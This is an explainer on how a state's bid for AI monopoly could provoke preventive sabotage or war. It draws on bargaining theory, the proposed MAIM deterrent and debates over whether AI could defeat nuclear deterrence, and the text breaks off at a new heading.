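# Preventive attack and war provoked by a bid for AI monopoly

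## The argument and the terms it uses

A preventive attack is force or sabotage that a state uses now because it expects to be in a weaker position later. A *bid for AI monopoly* is an attempt by a state, or a company it backs, to gain a lead in artificial intelligence that no rival could ever reverse. Writers on AI governance discuss the danger that rivals might respond to such a bid with a preventive attack while they still had the means. The rivals might hack the project, bomb its data centers (the buildings that house the specialized chips used to train and run AI systems) or go to war. The discussion mostly concerns the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both of which have nuclear weapons.

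### The argument in five steps

1. A large enough AI lead could be permanent. The leader could use AI to build still better AI, pull out of reach, and then dominate every other state. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle, and *Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence* deals with them.
2. Rivals would see the lead coming. They would have to learn that a project was close to success before it succeeded, and believe what they learned. *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed deterrent* and *How likely governments are to attack* both turn on this.
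3. Rivals would fear losing their security for good, or fear that everyone would lose control of the AI. *Why a rival's growing lead can make war look rational* explains why the leader's promises might not calm them.
4. Rivals could still stop the project. See *Whether an AI project can be stopped, and for how long*.
5. Some rival would therefore try, and the attempt could grow into war. *What states did about rivals' nuclear programs* covers the nearest historical record, and *How likely governments are to attack* covers the AI case.

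*Ways to make an attack less tempting* discusses where this chain could be broken. *Whether seeking AI dominance is more dangerous than having it* compares the danger of the bid with the danger of its success.

The argument depends on what governments believe, which makes it harder to refute than it looks. If a rival's leaders think a lead is permanent, they have the same motive to attack as if it were, even if it would fade within months. Likewise, a government may launch a strike that would fail if its generals expect it to work. Disbelief can also make war less likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers with no experience of vastly superhuman AI to dismiss it as science fiction, and they count this among the reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen.

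The two fears in the third step come from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The first is that a developer in a hurry might lose control of its AI, which would endanger every state. The second is that the developer might keep control, and the AI would then threaten the survival of the developer's rivals. The leader therefore cannot reassure its rivals simply by proving that its AI is safe, because better control over the AI removes the first fear but increases the second.

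### Preventive and preemptive attack

Suppose country A learns that country B's bombers are on the runway, fueled and under orders to take off tonight. If A bombs the runway this afternoon, the attack is *preemptive*, because A thinks B is about to strike and wants to strike first. Now suppose B has no plan to attack anyone but is building a factory that will give it five times as many bombers as A within three years. If A bombs the factory because it expects to be weaker later, the attack is *preventive*.

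A strike on a data center would be preventive if the attacker feared that the AI model being trained there might give its owner unbeatable weapons in two years. It would be preemptive if the attacker thought that an AI there was about to direct an assault.

A preemptive attacker needs evidence about the enemy's orders and has hours or days to act on it, while a preventive attacker relies on a forecast of the enemy's growing power. The preventive attacker can choose when to strike, but it may be wrong about the whole trend. The target can calm a fear of imminent attack by sending its bomber crews home, but it has little way to calm a fear of its growing power other than to limit that growth.

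Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of preventive thinking from the nuclear era. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to prevent its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

An AI race could also create preemptive pressure. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make a state quick to attack in a crisis. This is a separate route to war, and the five-step argument does not depend on it.

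### Terms for AI

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. A single system could keep a company's accounts, write its software and prepare its court cases as well as the people who do so now. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people. It could, for example, design in an afternoon a missile defense that thousands of engineers had failed to design over decades. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

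An *intelligence explosion* is very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. In a race, it could turn a modest lead into an enormous one. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build its first model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The waiting times are then 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and their total never reaches 24 months, however many models the developer builds. A rival on the same path but one year behind would have finished only its first model at the 24-month mark.

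AI research may slow as each improvement becomes harder to find than the last, and sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite point out that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. If superintelligence arrived slowly, states would have time to adapt, and the first step of the argument would be much weaker.

### Terms for power and deterrence

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from a lesser condition, "subnuclear dominance". A cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's power grid and water supply would give a state only subnuclear dominance, because the rival could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. A defense that stopped all of those missiles would give the state a decisive strategic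 advantage.

*Unipolarity* means that one actor holds dominant power. *Multipolarity* is the opposite, as in Europe before 1914, where several great powers balanced one another. Many people describe the 1990s as unipolar because the United States had no equal, but even then it could not have disarmed Russia. A successful bid for AI monopoly would produce a far more complete unipolarity.

A *commitment problem* arises when a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so nobody believes the promises it makes today. For example, a king who is about to double his army might swear never to invade his neighbor. Even if he means it, the neighbor knows that no court could hold him to the oath once he had the larger army.

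Deterrence means discouraging an act before anyone commits it. *Deterrence by denial* makes the act unlikely to succeed, as a bank vault does with theft. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens a penalty for the act, such as prison. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment, which requires a *secure second strike*, meaning nuclear forces that would survive a first strike and could still retaliate. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard example, because they could launch their missiles even if an enemy destroyed every base on land.

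A *red line* is a stated threshold that would trigger a response if crossed. A government might announce, for instance, that it will act against any foreign project that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Red lines matter to *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a proposed deterrent in which every state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for AI monopoly.

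### How the idea developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the possibility of preventive action in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which also brought the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" into wide use. The book is mainly about how people could keep control of a superintelligent machine, and the remarks on preventive action take up only a few pages. Rendall and colleagues cite those pages for the claim that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival could gain a decisive advantage. They also cite them for the claim that states would be especially likely to risk war over AI if they could see that the other side's leading systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

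For ten years, only specialists discussed this. On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security implications of economic relations with China, delivered its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

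The commissioners recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted Congress to direct the secretary of defense to grant the AI industry's supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the system the government uses to move defense orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Both measures are about speed, and neither addresses how China might respond. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they did not vote on this proposal separately.

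A Chinese reader could have understood the USCC's recommendation in two ways. Its stated goal was "U.S. AGI leadership", which could mean a lead that other countries might later overtake. But the USCC defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to a description of superintelligence. A planner in Beijing who believed that superintelligence would settle the contest permanently would have had grounds to see the recommendation as a bid for AI monopoly, even though the commissioners presented it as industrial policy.

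The replies came within months. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in a paper on the "Manhattan trap", argued that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM and claimed that it already described the position of the AI superpowers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, wrote a working paper on the risks of preventive attack.

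By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues were treating war as one of three dangers of a race, along with a rival winning it and humanity losing control of the result. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, then since the United States also has far more computing power, it is more likely to bid for a monopoly, and China is more likely to attack. In most of the American debate, these roles have been reversed, with China as the rival that must not be allowed to win.

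### The pace of AI progress in late 2026

Evidence that AI now speeds up AI research has made the question pressing. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR's researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI, according to the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The estimate is rough, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the old rate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement,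 or AI that builds better AI.

A doubling of the overall rate of progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labor, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra is on METR's staff but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better methods in turn come from researchers' labor and from computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, output rises only with the square root of labor, so the boost to labor must be the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic employees, asked informally,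 put their own speed-up at about 12 times. If the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though the calculation rests on a very simple model and Cotra calls the labor figure very uncertain.

Two other sets of measurements from November 2026 also show rapid progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. They report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict a fixed body of text. The models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022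 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The text came from OpenAI's own code, so the acceleration may be smaller on other subjects.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this picture by comparing extrapolations of METR's time horizons with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the method, while a plausible error in the human completion times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of improvement on METR's tests is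 therefore better established than the level that models have reached, and the level in everyday research is lower than the tests suggest. A government estimating how long it has before a rival pulls away would need to know both the rate and the level.

Foreign governments can read that a leading American company has doubled its rate of progress, but they would struggle to find out whether the acceleration will last. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz also points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue for one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace, and that data from unreleased models rules this out.

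## Why a rival's growing lead can make war look rational

Two states on the verge of war would both be better off agreeing to the likely result without fighting. A rising state should therefore be willing to offer concessions to a rival that is considering an attack, and the rival should be willing to accept them. Anyone who claims that an AI lead could cause a war has to explain why the two sides would fail to make that deal. Political scientists developed an explanation in the 1990s and 2000s, without AI in mind. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, draw on that work for the estimate discussed in *How likely governments are to attack*.

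### The puzzle of costly wars

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates why war is puzzling with an example of two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), and both would do better under any split that gives each at least $31. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range.

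Even when one side is stronger, the cost of war leaves a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. If one side would win 80% of the time, war is worth $60 to it and nothing to the other, so both do better with any split that gives the stronger side between $60 and $100. Relative power determines which side gets the better deal within that range.

Neither a government's decline nor its expectation of gaining more than it lost is enough to explain why it went to war. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it could offer its declining rival concessions now and more later.

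Fearon finds two sound explanations for why rational states fight. The first is private information. States know things about their own strength that they cannot safely reveal, and they have reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not have corrected the Russians without giving away its plans, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe it anyway.

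The second explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know everything. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in 1939. Britain became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted, though it should have become more willing to settle if ignorance had been the only problem.

Fearon also considered disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, though he doubted that they explain many wars. A permanent AI monopoly looks like such a prize, since only one state can hold it. Powell answers that the two sides could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser might not accept the result, which is again a commitment problem. Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's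 main explanations to a race for superintelligence and gives more weight to commitment problems.

### Why the rising state's promises fail

In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. The rising state need not be greedy or dishonest to demand better terms later. Its added power will let it get them without fighting, and it would be giving something up by not asking.

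Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were alarmed by the growth of Russia's army. Even without attacking Germany or its ally Austria-Hungary, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary feared for its own stability. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

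### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute goods, such as territory, markets or influence over a region, that are worth 1 a year to whoever holds them. Both states value a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit today (a discount factor of 0.9), so holding the goods permanently is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p* and a war next year with probability *q*. Either war would reduce its payoff by *c*. This setup simplifies Fearon's model, and the numbers here and in later examples are illustrative.

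If the declining state fights now, it has a chance *p* of holding the goods forever, so war is worth 10*p* − *c*. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most all of this year's goods, worth 1. From next year the rising state is stronger, and the declining state's chance of winning a war falls to *q*. The rising state will then concede only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is 10*q* − *c*, or nothing if fighting would be worse for the declining state than surrender. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10*q* − *c*).

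| Chance of winning now (*p*) | Chance of winning next year (*q*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Value of war now | Most that peace can give | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | −1 | 1 | Peace |

In the first row, the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 50% to 10%. War now is worth 4 to it. Peace is worth 1 this year and nothing afterwards, because a war next year would be worth 10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0 and the rising state would have no need to concede anything. In the second row, its chance falls only to 45%, so the rising state would still have to make concessions next year, and peace is worth 4.15 compared with 4 for war. The last two rows use the fall to 10% again but raise the cost of war. Peace becomes the better choice once that cost exceeds 4.

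The war in the first row leaves both sides worse off than a permanent even split. Each would get 5 from that split, while the declining state gets only 4 by fighting. If war also lowers the rising state's payoff by 1, it too gets only 4. The even split fails because both sides know the rising state would abandon it next year.

### Why speed matters

Powell's main finding is that bargaining fails when there is a large shift in power in a short time. The second row of the table could be the first year of a long decline. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by five percentage points a year, it would drop from 50% to 10% in eight years, and each year the rising state could offer enough to make peace the better choice. The declining state would end up as weak as in the first row, but it would never have had a reason to fight.

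Under Powell's general rule, bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the first row, if each side would lose 1 by fighting, each could secure 4 today. Together they would have 8 of the original 10, so the surplus is 2. Next year the rising state could secure 8 by fighting. That is worth 7.2 today, which is 3.2 more than it could secure now. Because 3.2 is greater than 2, the rising state would not later keep any promise generous enough to prevent the war.

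The more the rising state concedes, the further the declining state's chance of winning must fall before war becomes rational. If the rising state concedes as little as it can, as in the table, the declining state does better by going to war now whenever its chance of winning next year is below about 43%. If the rising state concedes as much as it would be willing to honor, that threshold drops to about 23%. A rising state that concedes more can therefore rise faster without provoking an attack, but only up to that limit.

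The same rule applies to preemptive attacks. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which has the same effect as a sudden loss of power.

Powell also describes a reason to attack even when power is not shifting. Keeping up with a rival forever may cost more than fighting it once. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". A state that could match its rival in AI only by spending a ruinous share of its income every year might reason the same way.

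### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the winner of a war takes the goods and keeps them. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused the war. The loser may recover, and then the commitment problem returns.

The objection changes the numbers considerably. Suppose that victory in the first row secured the goods for only three years, after which the rising state recovered and took them back. The prize would be worth 2.71 instead of 10, and war would be worth 0.5 × 2.71 − 1, or about 0.36, which is less than the 1 from peace. Victory would have to last at least five years for war to be the better choice. An attacker that can delay an AI project by only a year or two has a much weaker case for war than one that can end it, and *Whether an AI project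 can be stopped, and for how long* covers which is more realistic.

The example also assumes that the rising state cannot bind itself. Fearon notes that a state sometimes can, by handing over part of the source of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that AI makes binding promises harder in two ways. The first is the *power shift problem*. A penalty that would deter the United States from breaking its word today might mean little once AI had made the country vastly richer and stronger. If it pledged a trillion dollars as a guarantee of good behavior, for example, losing the money would matter much less after AI had multiplied the size of its economy. The second is the *type shift problem*. A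 rival might believe that the current president would never abuse an AI monopoly and still worry about the next president, or about how overwhelming power would change the current one.

Another assumption is that coming second is disastrous. In the first row, the declining state gets nothing after the first year. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead assumes that the country that loses the race still benefits from using the winner's AI. Its model is about whether to speed up development and does not include the option of attacking. Still, a government that expects to buy AI from the winner, as most countries now buy airliners from abroad, has little reason to start a war over who builds it first.

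Finally, the example treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that if winning a war would help a ruling faction stay in office, the faction may choose war even when a peaceful settlement would be better for the country as a whole.

### Why sabotage can be tempting when war is not

A state that would never start an open war might still consider hacking a rival's project or damaging its equipment. Sabotage is a smaller commitment than war, and the victim may not retaliate. If it does, the exchange could grow into a war neither side wanted.

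A state has reason to try sabotage when *sL* > *k* + *rW*. Here *s* is the chance that the sabotage succeeds, *L* is the loss that success would avert, *k* is the direct cost of the operation, *r* is the chance that it leads to war, and *W* is the loss from that war.

If *s* = 0.3, *L* = 4, *k* = 0.1 and *W* = 10, the expected gain from sabotage is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. With a 5% chance of war, the expected cost is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so sabotage looks worthwhile. At 15%, the expected cost rises to 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6, which is more than the expected gain. The two are equal when the chance of war is 11%.

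In the first example, war stopped being worthwhile once its losses exceeded 4. Here the losses from war are 10, and a state can still have reason to run a 5% risk of one. These risks add up, even though each decision could look sensible to the government that made it. If rivals carried out ten acts of sabotage, each with a separate 5% chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40%.

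The decision depends heavily on *r*, which nobody can measure. An official who puts the chance of war at 5% and a colleague who puts it at 15% will give opposite advice. The size of *W* matters as much. If the war might turn nuclear, raising *W* from 10 to 100, sabotage makes sense only when the chance of war is below 1.1%.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting against the other although both would be better off cooperating. In the model, cooperation gives the fastest economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other. The rivalry gets worse when they play repeatedly.

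Repeated play often helps cooperation, because a player who is cheated today can retaliate tomorrow. Fearon explains why this can fail with the example of two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace. Neither can rely on punishing a betrayal later, because he would be dead. A state that expected to lose its independence to a rival's AI would be in a similar position. Root does find that dangers shared by both countries, such as AI that nobody controls, could create conditions for cooperation.

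### When a rival cannot see the program

The argument so far assumes that the declining state knows exactly what its rival is doing. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, drop that assumption. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make. If rivals could see every such investment immediately, they could threaten to attack, the investor would back down, and peace would hold. But a government that can hide its program may be tempted to reveal the new weapon only once it is finished. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that a program exists.

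The political scientist David Lake, discussing the model and the 2003 Iraq War on the blog Duck of Minerva, says the model's key innovation is the delay between investment and results. A weapons program adds nothing to a state's strength until it is finished, and a rival can attack before then.

An extension of the first worked example shows how little suspicion may be enough to make war look rational. Suppose the declining state does not know whether its rival has a secret program. If the program exists, the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 10% next year, and peace is worth at most 1. If it does not, that chance will stay at 50%, and peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. War now is worth 4 in either case. War is therefore the better choice if the declining state thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the program exists. Just above that threshold, about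 five in six such wars would be fought against a rival that had no secret program. If the cost of war rises from 1 to 3, the threshold rises to about 44%.

A state watching a rival's weapons program can attack too early or wait too long. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state working on nuclear weapons while another watches through imperfect intelligence. The watcher prefers to wait until success seems imminent, because the program may stall and make war unnecessary. Chance determines when the program advances and when the watcher finds out, so the watcher sometimes attacks a program that was nowhere near success and is sometimes still waiting when the other state gets the bomb.

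Bas and Coe tested this on 219 cases, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. They found that preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of cases in which a nuclear program seemed less than four years from success and in 1.9% of those in which it seemed further off. *What states did about rivals' nuclear programs* covers the history.

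Bas and Coe also find that better intelligence can encourage a state to start a program. A monitoring state with good information knows when the program is still far from success and can leave it alone, which makes the early years safer for the state building it. The monitoring state then has to notice in time that the program has become a threat.

### Which features of AI matter most

Using AI to improve AI is the factor most likely to make a shift in power both large and fast. In Powell's terms, it could shorten the rivals' decline from eight years to one or two, leaving the leader too little time to compensate them along the way.

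The shift is also hard to see. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), observes that a missile force can be counted, while progress in AI is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters. Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and therefore favors moving quickly, provided that governments can follow one another's progress. The argument for openness fits the models of hidden programs well, but the argument for speed is harder to reconcile with Powell, because a faster transition also leaves less time for bargaining.

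AI development is only partly hidden from rivals. Kreps suggests that rivals could track computing hardware and energy use, and a large data center is hard to disguise. But better methods can spread through a company without any new construction. A foreign government might know how many chips a project has and still misjudge by a year or more how advanced its models are.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack stops a visible program because the state investing in it would rather give it up than be attacked. A rival would need a stronger threat to stop advanced AI than to stop a bomb, because a government that gave up AI would also lose new medicines, cheaper software and economic growth. Companies also do most AI development, and a rival may not distinguish them from the state. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind,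 a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American power.

Some kinds of uncertainty make war less likely. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. If Chinese leaders gave each of these three claims a 50% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, they would see a 12.5% chance of disaster, which is below the one-in-six threshold in the example above. At 60% each, the chance would be about 22%, and war would look better than peace. Small changes in several beliefs can therefore change the decision, although even at 22%, a rival that expected to catch up later would have less reason to fight.

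All of these thresholds assume fairly low losses from war. If the target had nuclear weapons, *c* could be far larger than any value in the table, and large enough to rule out an attack however steep the decline. Fearon, who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, does not expect AGI to upend the nuclear age.

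## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A state that loses an AI race but keeps a secure second strike can still destroy the winner's cities. An AI monopoly would therefore threaten a nuclear power's survival only if AI could disarm that power, shield the winner from its weapons or find some other way around them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is possible. Most nuclear specialists who have examined the individual weapons doubt it, though their argument is weaker if AI progress is very fast.

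### The weapons that might break deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues list possible AI-enabled superweapons of two kinds. Some would bring only subnuclear dominance, such as cyberweapons, next-generation drones and devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Others could bring a strategic monopoly:

- a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide
- a way to pinpoint every mobile missile launcher
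- a missile defense that stops all retaliation
- a "fog of war machine" that feeds the enemy elaborate deceptions.

They add "unknown unknowns", meaning weapons nobody can yet imagine. They argue more broadly that superintelligence would speed up all military invention, so its sole owner might overwhelm other states as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

Submarines are the hardest targets because radar barely penetrates seawater and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat could lose its cities. AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites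 that detect surface wakes.

Technical studies disagree about how well new technology could detect submarines. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, warned that the task of countering new detection methods "may be insuperable". Later work is more favorable to the submarines. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only the use of AI to process sonar recordings offered a real but modest improvement. That conclusion covers only the near term and submarines that can already evade detection, so it does not settle what a superintelligence could do in the 2030s. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that the same sensors and underwater drones can protect a country's submarines as well as threaten them, and expects missile submarines to remain reliable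 for at least 20 years, according to Winter-Levy.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. In most public models of an attack on these trucks, the attacker finds roughly where a truck is and then bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. Better surveillance greatly shrinks that area. A truck that moves at 50 kilometers an hour and stays out of sight for 30 minutes could be anywhere within about 2,000 square kilometers. If satellites lost it for only 3 minutes, the area would be about 20 square kilometers.

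A country with truck-mounted missiles can use netting, tunnels and decoys to make them harder to track. In his doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald found that cheap or existing countermeasures work against radar satellites. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he adds that other scholars underestimate the difficulty of tracking launchers because they assume the crews will operate them badly. However, Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russian and Chinese launchers stay in their garrisons in peacetime. A surprise attack might catch many of them before they dispersed.

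If a first strike destroyed most of the enemy's missiles, missile defense would only have to stop the rest. Suppose 15 of 300 missiles survive and the defense has an 80% chance of stopping each one. On average three would get through, and the chance of stopping all 15 would be about 3.5%. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles. Winter-Levy says that American planners are discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn the difference from the enemy's missile tests, which the enemy could alter to mislead it.

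A cyberattack might stop the enemy's leaders from ordering retaliation. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to undermine deterrence and also the hardest to assess. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 meters underground. Even a successful attack on the network might not be enough. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch its missiles automatically if its leaders were dead.

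### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

James Fearon gives the fullest reply in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a 2025 chapter in the Perry World House collection. He argues that AI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only by making possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense, and he thinks both are unlikely.

Fearon's main reason is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day, but a simultaneous attack on every submarine, truck, bomber and silo would happen only once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, and he does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success.

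To have a good chance of destroying an entire nuclear arsenal, an attacker needs a very high success rate against each target. Suppose the enemy has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 22% chance of destroying all 110. To raise that to 90%, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% against every target. In practice the failures might not be independent, because a single type of decoy that fooled the AI could save dozens of launchers.

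The confidence an attacker needs depends on what it hopes to gain. In a formal model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defines π as the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* as the damage from retaliation if the strike fails to do so, and *I* as a fixed cost. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Without the fixed cost, an attacker with a 50% chance of success needs a prize as large as the damage it risks. At 90% the prize needs to be only a ninth as large, and at 99% about a hundredth. AI that made success nearly certain would therefore remove most of the restraint on a first strike, provided the attacker trusted its estimate of π. The same paper concludes that deterrence fails in a race to AGI, but only because it assumes that AGI brings "absolute domination", which Fearon disputes.

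The defender's countermeasures can also be cheap. A defender can deploy more decoys, or let a commander choose among routes by tossing a coin in private, so that an AI can't predict the route before the order goes out. It can also "air-gap" critical computers, cutting them off from outside networks, and have officers carry random codes on paper. Some of this is also guesswork. Fearon says only that he would be surprised if there were no clever way to secure the necessary radio links.

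Even perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Drug smugglers get large cargoes past border guards, and a desperate state could use the same routes to hide small nuclear devices in its enemy's cities. It could also send underwater drones into ports or leave weapons on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defense. Fearon reports a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move them into lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy forces hunting them could not reach.

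Fearon answers the objection that AGI might also detect every smuggled bomb by saying, "That would really be something." He compares this style of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He argues that if AGI may have any power that physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to get it first would make little sense, he says, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

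Fearon sets a high standard for the attacker that not everyone accepts. The dominant academic view is that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The American government has long instead followed *damage limitation*, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could matter well before it made a perfect strike possible. Fearon accepts that AI might improve the odds of a first strike against forces that never changed, but he expects the threatened state to respond.

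### Limits on what AI can compute

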